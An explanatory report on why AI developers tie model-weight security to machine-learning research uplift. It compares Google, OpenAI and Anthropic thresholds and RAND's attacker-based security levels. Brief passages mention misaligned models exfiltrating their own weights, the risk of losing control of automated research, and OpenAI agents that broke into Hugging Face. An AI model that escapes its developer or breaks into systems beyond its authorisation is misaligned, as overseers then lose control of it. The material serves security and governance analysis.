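# Machine Learning Research Uplift as a Reason to Secure Model Weights

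## What research uplift and model weights are

Research uplift is how much faster people do AI research when they use an AI system. Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models cite it in their safety policies as a reason to protect those models more strongly against theft. The protection covers a model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips to run the model can use it and alter it at will. The worry is that a rival laboratory, a foreign state, or anyone at all if the weights end up on the open internet, could use the stolen model for AI research and catch up.

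### The work that a model speeds up

Building a large AI model is partly engineering and partly experimental science. *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides the work into two broad kinds. One is engineering, which includes writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing training. The other is closer to what a laboratory scientist does. For example, a researcher might suspect that a different mix of training text would make a model better at mathematics, and write code to test the idea on a small model. If the run crashes overnight, the researcher has to find the bug and start again. Once a run finishes, the researcher has to decide whether a gain of half a percentage point is real or noise. Most such ideas are dropped at this stage, and the few that survive go into a full-scale training run. The main stage of that run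 takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

Current models help at nearly every point in that story. They write code, find bugs and reproduce other people's work. In a test called CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Anthropic notes that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had more or less exhausted the test fifteen months later. Help with judgment is harder to measure. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment in which Anthropic looked at difficult junctures in real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and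 64% by April 2026. This result may be more informative than the CORE-Bench one, since a day of research is largely a string of such choices.

A model does much less to shorten the wait for experiments to run. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, four of human work and six of waiting for experiments. A model that doubles the speed of the human work cuts the total to eight weeks, making the project 1.25 times as fast. Even if the human work took no time, the six weeks of waiting would remain, and the project would be only about 1.7 times as fast. This calculation understates the possible speed-up, because researchers with time to spare can design better experiments and waste fewer chips on bad ones. How much faster a person works is therefore different from how much faster AI improves. The usual measure of faster AI improvement is the progress multiplier, which is the pace of AI progress with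 AI help divided by the pace without it.

Estimates of how much higher staff productivity speeds up overall progress differ widely. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it saw among its staff, or about a fortyfold gain. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, is very sceptical of that estimate in its reply, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and guesses that a fivefold speed-up in people's work would be enough. A company whose staff work four times as fast would be most of the way to doubling its pace by Redwood's estimate, but would have barely begun to accelerate by Anthropic's.

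### Uplift and full automation

Research uplift is the speedup that AI researchers get from using AI. It is easy to confuse with full research automation, in which an AI system does the researchers' work without them. With research uplift, a laboratory's two hundred researchers might still choose the questions, read the results and argue about what to do next, while a model writes their code and runs their analyses, so that they finish in one year what would otherwise have taken two. If research were fully automated, the same laboratory could give a model an objective and a budget of chips, and copies of the model would propose the experiments, run them and train the next model without human involvement.

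Both laboratories might move at the same speed, but if the two hundred people left, only the automated one would keep going. This difference matters for theft because a thief would still need capable researchers to use a model that only provides uplift, but would mostly need chips to use one capable of full automation. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes Anthropic's scenario for full automation, in which only computing power limits the pace of progress.

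Uplift matters even before AI research is fully automated. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and objected that the company's argument overlooked how much AI research could accelerate before full automation (METR, 2026).

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI divide each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the result on a scale from no AI involvement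 to full autonomy. At the "leading" grade, just below full autonomy, the model carries out most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. More than 90% of the work was graded "collaborating" or higher, and none of it reached full autonomy.

A Claude model did the grading, which is one reason to treat the index with caution. Another is that the index measures who does the work, not how much faster the work goes. A model could lead a quarter of all tasks and still speed up research very little if the slow tasks were not among them.

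The best evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed some of its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks with clear specifications. This uplift was large but fell short of automation. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's view that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training.

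*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without the extra AI help, and that help multiplied its progress by about 1.7. Its researchers already had some AI help a year earlier, so the multiplier relative to no AI at all would be higher.

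Outsiders cannot check much of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University policy research centre CSET, says the evidence on AI's part in AI research depends almost wholly on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Even METR, which had unusual access, had to publish without most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. The company described those redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic therefore already treats some knowledge about its research as something that could help a competitor speed up, and its weights would be much more useful to a competitor than that knowledge.

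### What a copy of the weights gives its holder

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large set of simple, connected calculating units. Each connection has a strength, which is a number called a weight. Before training, the weights are useless. During training, an algorithm feeds the network enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. All of the finished model's abilities, such as writing a proof or debugging a training run, come from the final values of its weights.

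The weights are stored in files, which run to terabytes for the largest models, according to RAND (2024), the American research organisation whose study of weight security most of the later debate builds on. RAND concentrated on weights because they combine everything expensive that goes into training a model, including the chips, the data and the improvements in technique. It cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. RAND estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Someone who has the weights needs only chips and the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect, to run the model. RAND thinks an attacker might work out the architecture from the weights.

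Someone who copies the weight files therefore has the working model, identical to the original in every number, whereas someone who steals the blueprint of a jet engine still has to build the engine. The original files also stay in place, so their owner may not notice the theft.

The owner also cannot recover a model's weights once someone else has copied them. Bengio and colleagues note that a hosting site can take down the files of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, but people who have already saved them can keep them and pass them on. The same is true of leaked weights. RAND reported in 2024 that the weights of a leading model had permanently leaked once, perhaps twice, citing news reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. As of December 2025, however, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented case of deliberate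 weight theft.

Most people who use a leading model have no access to its weights. They use an app, or their software sends requests through an API (an interface that lets programs communicate), and the model runs on the developer's machines. The developer can read the traffic, filter requests and answers, close accounts, and fix a flaw for every user at once. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples), but the developer can monitor this too.

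None of those controls works once someone else has the weights. That person can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and Bengio and colleagues list many studies in which researchers have undone safeguards on open-weight models. Whoever has the weights can also retrain the model for a purpose its developer never intended, and run it where nobody else sees what it is doing.

Avoiding safeguards is probably the least important reason to steal weights for research uplift. Safeguards that block questions about nerve agents still allow requests to debug a training script, and a rival's script looks much like any other customer's. Having the weights lets the thief use the model independently of its developer. The thief can retrain it on private code and past experiments without showing them to a competitor, run as many copies as the available chips allow, and keep using it without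 the risk of a closed account. The stolen model may also be one that the developer uses internally and does not sell. However, the thief does not get the newer versions that paying customers receive.

### Thresholds, gaps and the case for stronger locks

Developers who promise to protect their weights mostly tie the promise to capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which they say they will apply stated safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies and finds such thresholds in nine and commitments on weight security in eleven. Some policies set separate thresholds for speeding up AI research and for automating it.

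Security against theft is graded by the kind of attacker it can stop, since a lock that stops a teenager will not stop an intelligence agency. RAND's scale, which Google uses in its policy, has five levels, ranging from stopping amateurs to plausibly stopping the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

How much a theft matters also depends on how far ahead the victim was. A capability gap is how far one developer's best models trail another's, usually measured in months. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones at less than a year, though such figures date quickly. When the gap is small, a stolen model gives the thief little that a free download would not. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what other available models already pose. RAND describes the extreme case, in which a developer has published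 a model's weights and securing particular copies no longer has any value.

METR finds that the dangers the policies name most often are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The first two are clear reasons to secure model weights. A stolen model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, for example, is dangerous immediately. The case is less obvious for AI research, because a stolen model that is very good at debugging training runs does no immediate harm and may never do any.

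If it does, the harm comes at the end of a longer chain. Someone has to obtain the weights, use them to speed up research, advance further than they otherwise would have, and then build or do something that leaves the world worse off than if they had stayed behind. In METR's own explanation of the danger, which is similarly indirect, automated research could make AI abilities grow or spread faster than people can put oversight and safeguards in place. Each step could fail, while security measures cost money and hinder the developer's own researchers from the start. Why, then, should an ability that harms nobody directly call for stronger security?

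## How developers tie security requirements to research uplift

The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, answers that question most fully. This policy on severe risks from AI, now in version 3.1, covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and AI research. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, Google recommends a security level it calls 2+, which starts from RAND's second level and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Although the ability to do AI research does no direct harm, Google recommends stronger protection for it, with Security Level 3 for a model that substantially speeds up the research and Level 4 for one that can automate it.

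### Google's thresholds and its reasons for them

Google calls the lower threshold "ML R&D acceleration level 1" (ML R&D is machine learning research and development). A model reaches it once people have used the model to accelerate AI development and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. A model reaches the higher threshold, "ML R&D automation level 1", when it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at about the same total cost.

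At the lower threshold, Google DeepMind worries that anyone with unrestricted access to the model could develop more powerful models and other dangerous abilities much faster. A theft might then leave society much less able to govern powerful AI and adjust to it, perhaps for a long time. One reason Google gives for stopping at Level 3 is that it expects the acceleration to come from models combined with a company's own ways of working, not from the model alone. A thief who takes only the weights would miss part of the benefit, and Google considers this a reason against any security that would substantially hold back innovation.

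Google attaches no such reservation to the higher threshold. It thinks anyone with enough computing power could use an automated researcher to quickly reach abilities far beyond any others in the policy. This could be catastrophic if nobody has an effective defence, so Google recommends exceptional security even if it substantially hinders innovation. The difference makes sense because a thief could use such a model without a research team.

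Google accepts less security for models that help with biological weapons or cyberattacks than for models that help with AI research, and its reasons help explain the difference. People with modest resources would gain the most from a model that helps with biological weapons, and Google thinks they are unlikely to be able to steal the weights. That argument has a gap, because a more capable thief could steal the weights and publish them. A state might well want a model that helps with cyberattacks, but Google expects defenders to use AI too and society to adapt.

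Neither reassurance applies to AI research. The groups that would gain most from a stolen research model are those that already have chips and researchers. These are mostly rival companies and states, and some states are very good at stealing. Adaptation is also a poor remedy when the fear is that progress will leave too little time to adapt. Google does not make this comparison, but it is arguably a better case for Level 3 than the one Google gives there.

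The security levels commit Google to less than they seem to. Google describes each level as the minimum that the whole field should apply, and says the recommendations will have little social value unless everyone follows them. Google can also accept less protection for a model if it judges that to be adequate, for example because similar models elsewhere are no better protected.

Google adopts the goals of RAND's levels but leaves the specific measures open. At Level 3, these may include controls that stop anyone from accessing the weights alone. Level 4 may add measures to isolate the weights and harden the data centres. Google acknowledges in a footnote that RAND did not design its scale for AI research, and uses it because nothing more useful exists.

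### From "uplift" to "acceleration"

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, set thresholds for research uplift but did not yet assign security levels to them. The framework already had a scale of security levels, from ordinary industry practice to weights that people generally cannot access. A model would reach the lower threshold if it could significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress (better techniques rather than more chips), or comparably accelerate other research groups. Google worried that mismanaging such a model could help malicious actors build and misuse their own advanced AI.

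In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) named the threshold "Machine Learning R&D uplift level 1" in version 2 and recommended Level 3 for it. It recommended Level 4 for a model that could automate all of AI research at a competitive cost. The example also changed from a tripling of algorithmic progress to a doubling of AI progress compared with 2020 to 2024.

The 2024 threshold refers to tripling the rate of algorithmic progress, while the 2025 threshold refers to doubling the rate of AI progress overall, so the newer threshold isn't necessarily lower. If half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power, tripling the algorithmic half alone would double the total (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2), and the two thresholds would coincide. If algorithms contribute less than half, a model could have crossed the 2024 threshold without crossing the 2025 one.

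Google's reason also changed. In 2024, the danger it described depended on a malicious actor obtaining advanced AI. In *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, Google DeepMind said that the uncontrolled spread of these abilities could make it much harder for society to manage and adapt to rapid AI development. By this reasoning, a theft could do harm even if the thief had ordinary commercial motives, because more groups would be developing AI quickly at the same time. This makes the case for security broader but harder to test, since it no longer depends on a particular misuse.

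Version 3 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) replaced "uplift" with "acceleration" and dropped the example of a doubling, which left "substantially" without a number. It also moved AI research from the list of misuse risks into its own category. This version was the first to include the reservation about weights and ways of working. Although that reservation is an argument for weaker security, Google kept its recommendation at Level 3.

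A smaller change may matter more than that one, because version 3 covers only a model that "has been used" to accelerate AI development, whereas version 2 covered one that "can or has been used" to do so. Google can observe past acceleration more easily than it can predict future acceleration, but the weights that produce it exist, and are worth stealing, before anyone can see a change in the pace of progress. Google partly compensates by setting alert thresholds slightly below the real ones, so that it can start preparing a response.

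The current wording also does not cover how much a thief would gain. Google DeepMind says it may judge the threshold partly by how much its own research has sped up, because it does not expect any other group to put significantly more effort into AI research. This is a reasonable way to estimate the most anyone could gain from the model, but a poor way to estimate the transfer share, the fraction of that speed-up that someone else would get from the same weights. The 2024 version came closer to covering the transfer share because it mentioned "other AI research groups", a phrase Google has since dropped.

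*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which announced version 3 of Google's framework, adds misalignment to theft as a danger of models that can do machine learning research. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. A model with this research ability might act without direction, and AI companies would probably build it into their own development work. Google points out that security against theft also guards against a model copying its own weights out of the company.

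Version 3.1, from April 2026, kept both research thresholds and both security levels, but raised the recommendation for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation from Level 2 to 2+. The recommendations for research uplift therefore differ less from those for the other dangers than before.

### OpenAI's early start

OpenAI reaches a similar requirement by a different argument. Its *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three abilities: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

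OpenAI requires security controls for a model that is High in biology, cyberattacks or self-improvement. For biology and cyberattacks, it requires safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use the model. For cyberattacks, it also requires safeguards against misalignment when the company uses the model internally on a large scale. For self-improvement, it lists only the security controls.

OpenAI says that reaching High suggests that self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate". It will need large investments in safety research, operations and security by the time a model reaches Critical, so it wants to make significant progress on them at the High stage. The reason it gives does not involve theft by rivals.

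The argument is about lead time. It would hold even if a thief could do nothing useful with the stolen weights, provided that the later model is dangerous and good security takes years to build. Google also said in its 2025 announcement that the necessary security will take time. The argument depends on the time between High and Critical. If the interval is short, security work that starts at High will finish too late. If it is very long, the company pays for protection years before it needs it.

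OpenAI names safety research and operations alongside security in its reason for the requirement, but the requirement covers only security. One possible explanation, which OpenAI does not give, is that misuse filters would do little to stop a rival's ordinary research requests.

OpenAI lists the same controls for every High model: strict limits on who can access the weights, strong authentication, encryption, round-the-clock monitoring, tests by simulated attackers and independent audits. It aligns them with general security standards such as ISO 27001, but does not give a RAND level or say which attackers the controls should stop. A model that is already High in biology must have all of these controls, so later crossing the self-improvement threshold adds no new ones. Google, by contrast, recommends a higher security level for research uplift than for biology.

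OpenAI defines Critical self-improvement as fully automated AI research, shown by either of two signs. One is an AI agent that is better at research than any human scientist. The other is several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace, so that a jump like the one from its model o1 to o3 would take, for example, four weeks. OpenAI fears that at this pace new abilities and risks could appear faster than its oversight could deal with them, and that people might lose control of the system. Its policy is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the change, notes that OpenAI had not yet worked them out.

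Version 2 dropped a more direct statement about theft. In the beta version of the policy, OpenAI had promised to tailor security to any model whose risk before safeguards was high or critical, in order "to prevent model exfiltration". Self-improvement was then part of a broader category called model autonomy. OpenAI separated it in 2025 because it saw a distinct danger in rapid acceleration that would be hard to track and might be irreversible.

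OpenAI was still using version 2 in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* designated the model Astra as the first to reach Critical for cyberattacks. A successor to version 2 seems likely. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company would change the policy to bring its safeguards for training and for deployment together. In late September, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its practices for training.

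A danger other than research uplift can trigger strict security first, as happened with Astra. OpenAI required its strictest safeguards for work with Astra because of the model's possible cyber abilities. It cut risky workloads off from the internet and from other internal networks, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and reduced standing access for employees and programs. OpenAI mainly wanted to stop the model from reaching things it should not, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but several of these barriers would also hinder someone trying to steal the weights. In the same announcement, OpenAI cited "rapid progress in our internal research" as adding urgency, but this progress did not trigger the safeguards.

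### Anthropic before and after version 3

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grades safeguards by AI Safety Level (ASL). In October 2024, the company used a single threshold for models that could either automate the work of a junior researcher or dramatically accelerate AI progress. It said such models might speed up AI development unpredictably. It wanted elevated security for them, potentially ASL-4 or higher, and further safety assurances, so that faster development would not outpace its ability to deal with new risks.

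In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold in two. The first, AI R&D-4, covered a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and it required the ASL-3 security standard. The second, AI R&D-5, covered a model that could dramatically accelerate AI development. It required at least the ASL-4 standard, which was meant to stop theft by states, and Anthropic expected that it might need more. Anthropic also promised that at AI R&D-4 it would make a written case that it had identified the main risks from a misaligned model and reduced them to an acceptable level, and it expected to need a similar case at AI R&D-5. Version 2.2 of the policy, which METR used in its comparison of twelve companies' policies, kept the same thresholds.

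Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration as one year bringing as much growth in effective training compute as two average years between 2018 and 2024. Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Anthropic estimated the average growth at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was roughly a thousandfold in a single year (35 × 35 is 1,225).

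At Anthropic, as at OpenAI, a danger other than research uplift triggered the security requirements first. The company adopted the ASL-3 standard in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would give meaningful help with weapons of mass destruction.

Version 3, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For weight security, the 2025 policy required Anthropic to reach at least ASL-4 if a model crossed AI R&D-5, but a standard that Anthropic only recommends to the industry is not binding on any company, including Anthropic. The change brings the company closer to Google, which has described its security levels as recommendations to the field since it first attached them to thresholds.

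The case for this arrangement is that one company's security does little good if a thief can steal an equally capable model from a less careful competitor. The drawback is that every company can wait for the others to act. Google called security a collective-action problem in 2025, and calling a measure a recommendation does not by itself solve that problem.

The table sets out the current thresholds at Google and OpenAI and, for Anthropic, the last ones before version 3.

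| Threshold | Trigger | Security | Other safeguards | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | RAND Level 3, as a recommendation | Safeguards and a safety case for external and high-risk internal use | A thief could advance faster, and society might struggle to adapt |
| Google, automation level 1 | The model can do the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at similar cost | RAND Level 4, as a recommendation | The same | A thief with enough chips could quickly reach far more powerful AI |
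| OpenAI, High self-improvement | Like giving every researcher a strong mid-career assistant | OpenAI's controls for all High models | None listed for this threshold | Preparation for Critical |
| OpenAI, Critical self-improvement | Fully automated AI research, or a fivefold speed-up for several months | Not specified in version 2; development halts until it is | Not specified in version 2; the same halt applies | Oversight might not keep up |
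| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 (2025) | Full automation of an entry-level remote researcher's work | ASL-3 | A written case on misalignment risks | AI development might outrun safeguards |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 (2025) | Two years of average progress in one | At least ASL-4 | A similar case expected | The same |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disagree about how much security a given amount of research uplift requires, even allowing for differences in how they measure it. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model that doubled the pace of AI progress would have required protection against theft by states. Google gave a doubling as its example of what called for Level 3, but later removed the figure. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a fivefold speed-up, so a doubling would leave the model at High, with the same controls as a model that can help a novice make a known biological weapon. Anthropic measures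 progress in effective compute, while OpenAI uses the time between model generations.

### Whether security is the main response

OpenAI's High threshold is the best example of a developer treating research uplift mainly as a security matter, but reaching it may also lead to a review of safeguards against misalignment. In a separate table of abilities that it is still studying, OpenAI says that a model rated High in any tracked category should prompt a report on those safeguards. If OpenAI follows this, even a model that reaches High only in self-improvement would prompt such a report.

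The description fits Google less well. When a model crosses either research threshold, Google DeepMind requires deployment safeguards such as limits on what the model can do, monitoring, audits and training to behave as intended. The company must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a governance body must approve it before Google releases the model to outsiders or puts it to high-risk use inside the company.

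Google gives the automation of AI research as an example of high-risk internal use. A model that has sped up Google's research enough to cross the threshold has probably been doing such work already, so the deployment safeguards would apply to it almost automatically. Version 3 used the phrase "large scale" internal use instead. The newer wording could cover a small team that gives a model control of a few important experiments, but it would not cover thousands of employees using the model to draft emails.

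In Google's policy, security applies earlier than the deployment safeguards. Google requires the deployment safeguards for external release and high-risk internal use but not for further development, which the security recommendation also covers. If Google had a finished model that it had not yet put to use, security might be the only safeguard that the model's research ability triggered under the policy.

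Anthropic's 2025 thresholds combined the two approaches, with a security standard against theft and a written case about misalignment. The written case addresses what the model might do while Anthropic is using it, a risk that securing the weights would not reduce.

The three companies agree on security but differ on what else to require. They may agree on security because it helps against several dangers at once. Google DeepMind observes that protecting weights from theft and tampering helps against both misuse and the dangers of AI research. A company can therefore justify securing its weights without deciding whether it is more worried about a rival catching up, a terrorist using the model, or the model escaping. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that any of them has a strong argument about rivals in particular.

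### What the law requires

None of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to make weight security depend on research uplift. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights, but it sets no research threshold above which the protection must be stronger. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach. The EU code is voluntary, though signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must choose which attackers to defend against based on what their models can do, and the code lists automating AI research among the abilities to consider when looking for risks. The code comes closest of the three to linking security to research uplift, but it prescribes no particular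 level of security.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the requirements of SB 53 and the EU code. The framework classifies self-improvement under loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, modify or shut down a model. To protect unreleased weights, its security section lists encryption, approval by more than one person, detailed logs and staff screening, but none of these measures becomes stricter when a model gets better at AI research.

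The definition of harm may be part of the reason. OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if, for example, a model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or to $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Those figures follow SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. A stolen model that helps a competitor catch up over eighteen months causes no single incident. It could contribute to one later through what the competitor builds, but that harm would be hard to trace back to the theft.

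Keeping two policies also affects what a regulator can enforce. SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes under the law, so California could enforce a promise to strengthen security at an uplift threshold if the developer included it in that framework. OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework for SB 53. The rule for High self-improvement, however, is in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still called "the foundation" of its approach but which probably remains voluntary.

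The EU code might eventually create this link indirectly. According to a sample framework from METR (2025), signatories must adopt a safety framework that is "state of the art", a term the code defines as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". If most leading developers tied weight security to research uplift, a regulator could argue that a signatory without such a rule had fallen behind the state of the art. The argument would be harder to make while leading developers disagree about the threshold and the level of protection, and while Google calls its own levels recommendations.

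## Who could steal frontier weights and what each security level stops

Google takes its recommended security levels for research uplift from the scale RAND published in 2024. Whether Level 3 or Level 4 would stop a rival from stealing a research model depends on who the rival is and how much effort it will put in.

### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 people, including security staff at leading AI companies, government specialists and two experts on insider threats. It used the interviews and published work to compile 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Some are digital, such as exploiting software flaws or misusing an employee's login. Others involve getting into a building, going through a supplier, or bribing or blackmailing staff. A few apply only to AI models. Attackers had already used the vast majority of the 38 against real systems of various kinds.

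Experts then scored how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (OC stands for operational capacity). An attacker's class depends on the operation, so an intelligence agency is in OC4 on a routine job but could be in OC5 when its government makes one theft a top priority.

| Attacker class | Typical operations | What the matching security level promises |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack indiscriminately | SL1 likely stops them |
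| OC2 | Professional hackers working alone, and capable groups on untargeted or low-priority jobs | SL2 likely stops most of them |
| OC3 | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | SL3 likely stops them |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 likely stops most of them |
| OC5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | SL5 could plausibly stop most of them |

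RAND assigned each protective measure to the lowest security level whose matching attackers could feasibly use the attack method that the measure guards against. Eight of the 38 methods are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 attackers but feasible for OC4 or OC5, which is one reason Level 4 requires so much more than Level 3.

The scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts agreed much less about states than about weaker attackers. Each score also covers only one operation, so repeated attempts make theft more likely, and a state that runs many operations a year can keep trying. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, for example, twenty independent attempts would have about a 64% chance of at least one success.

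### The five levels

A company gets much of Level 1 by using modern cloud services and commercial security products sensibly. It controls who can reach sensitive files, keeps a log, requires a second proof of identity at login and encrypts the weights as best it can. RAND considers this adequate only against the most trivial attackers.

Level 2 applies good industry practice everywhere, because an attacker needs only one weak point. The developer keeps weights on servers and off staff laptops, tracks every copy, and pays outsiders to test its defences. The experts largely agreed on these measures, and many thought organisations outside AI already did much of this. Level 2's main gap is that it does not address insiders, who RAND says are among the biggest risks to a system at this level.

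Google's Level 2+ is meant to cover part of that gap. It adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Both belong to OC3 on RAND's scale, so its aim overlaps with that of Level 3, and the difference must be in how thorough the protection is. For instance, a developer might add a programme for detecting malicious employees without rebuilding all the software staff use to work with the weights. RAND's scale has no step between 2 and 3, so an outsider cannot check a claim to have reached 2+ against RAND's list of measures.

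At Level 3 a company can no longer trust its own staff by default. RAND assumes that the attacker starts with an advantage, such as working at the company, knowing of a flaw that nobody else has found, or having studied the system for longer than its builders. The main defence is to leave as little as possible to attack. Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, sensitive actions need more than one person's approval, and both people and programs watch for unusual behaviour. The company also monitors its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners, and keeps two independent layers of defence in case one fails.

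Some of the experts said that weights could not be secure unless a company cut the number of people who could access them to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Better software reduces the conflict between security and access by letting researchers run or retrain a model without being able to read the whole file. This matters a great deal for research uplift because research staff are the people who need the model most.

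Level 3 is meant to stop a commercial rival's spies but not a state's intelligence service. Level 4 is meant to stop standard state operations, so RAND no longer relies on software guarantees or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. The developer isolates the stored weights, uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave, and maintains four independent layers of defence. It also vets its investors and occasionally tests the integrity of its employees. RAND expects Level 4 to reduce productivity and convenience considerably more than Level 3 does.

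The limit on outgoing data works because model weights are far larger than the text a model produces. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out only 1 megabyte a second, copying the whole model would take about 23 days, which gives the developer time to notice. The same connection could still carry more than 150,000 words of answers every second. The experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some considered it extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. It probably disrupts research more than answering customers, since training one model across several sites can require moving about as much data as the weights contain.

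The experts agreed far more about confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted outside a protected part of the hardware even while a program is using them. They overwhelmingly saw it as the next step for weight security, but in mid-2024 RAND judged that it was not ready for everyday use.

At Level 5, all weights except the copies that serve customers sit on a network with no outside connection, and nobody enters unsupervised. The developer makes its own hardware and software or buys them from an extremely reliable source. It keeps eight independent layers of defence and accepts that a critical fault may take longer to fix, because engineers cannot simply plug in a device to diagnose it.

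RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve Level 5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. It also thought that standard products and practices could not protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

Even specialists are uncertain how much protection the highest security levels provide. Some of the experts believed that Level 3 would be enough against every attacker, while others believed that no system would ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. No one has tested the levels by having a state try to steal the same weights at each one, so Levels 4 and 5 are better read as informed lists of what to build than as measured probabilities of keeping a spy out.

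### A standard for Level 5

Two years later, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) described in more detail what a developer would have to build. It is a first draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025 and draws on about a hundred technical specialists from AI laboratories, governments and data centre companies. Security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but according to the draft this does not imply endorsement.

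The draft connects weight security to AI research more directly than RAND does. It names a laboratory close to full research automation as a primary use case for Level 5. Thiergart and colleagues argue that at that stage, a model's value comes increasingly from the research it does inside the company and less from serving customers. They expect states to have strong incentives to steal such a model, or to stop a rival from having it. They plan for an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation.

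Keeping the model in-house would also remove one of the main obstacles to protecting it. A model that serves customers has to be reachable from the internet, but an automated researcher could run on an isolated network if its owner gave up selling access to it.

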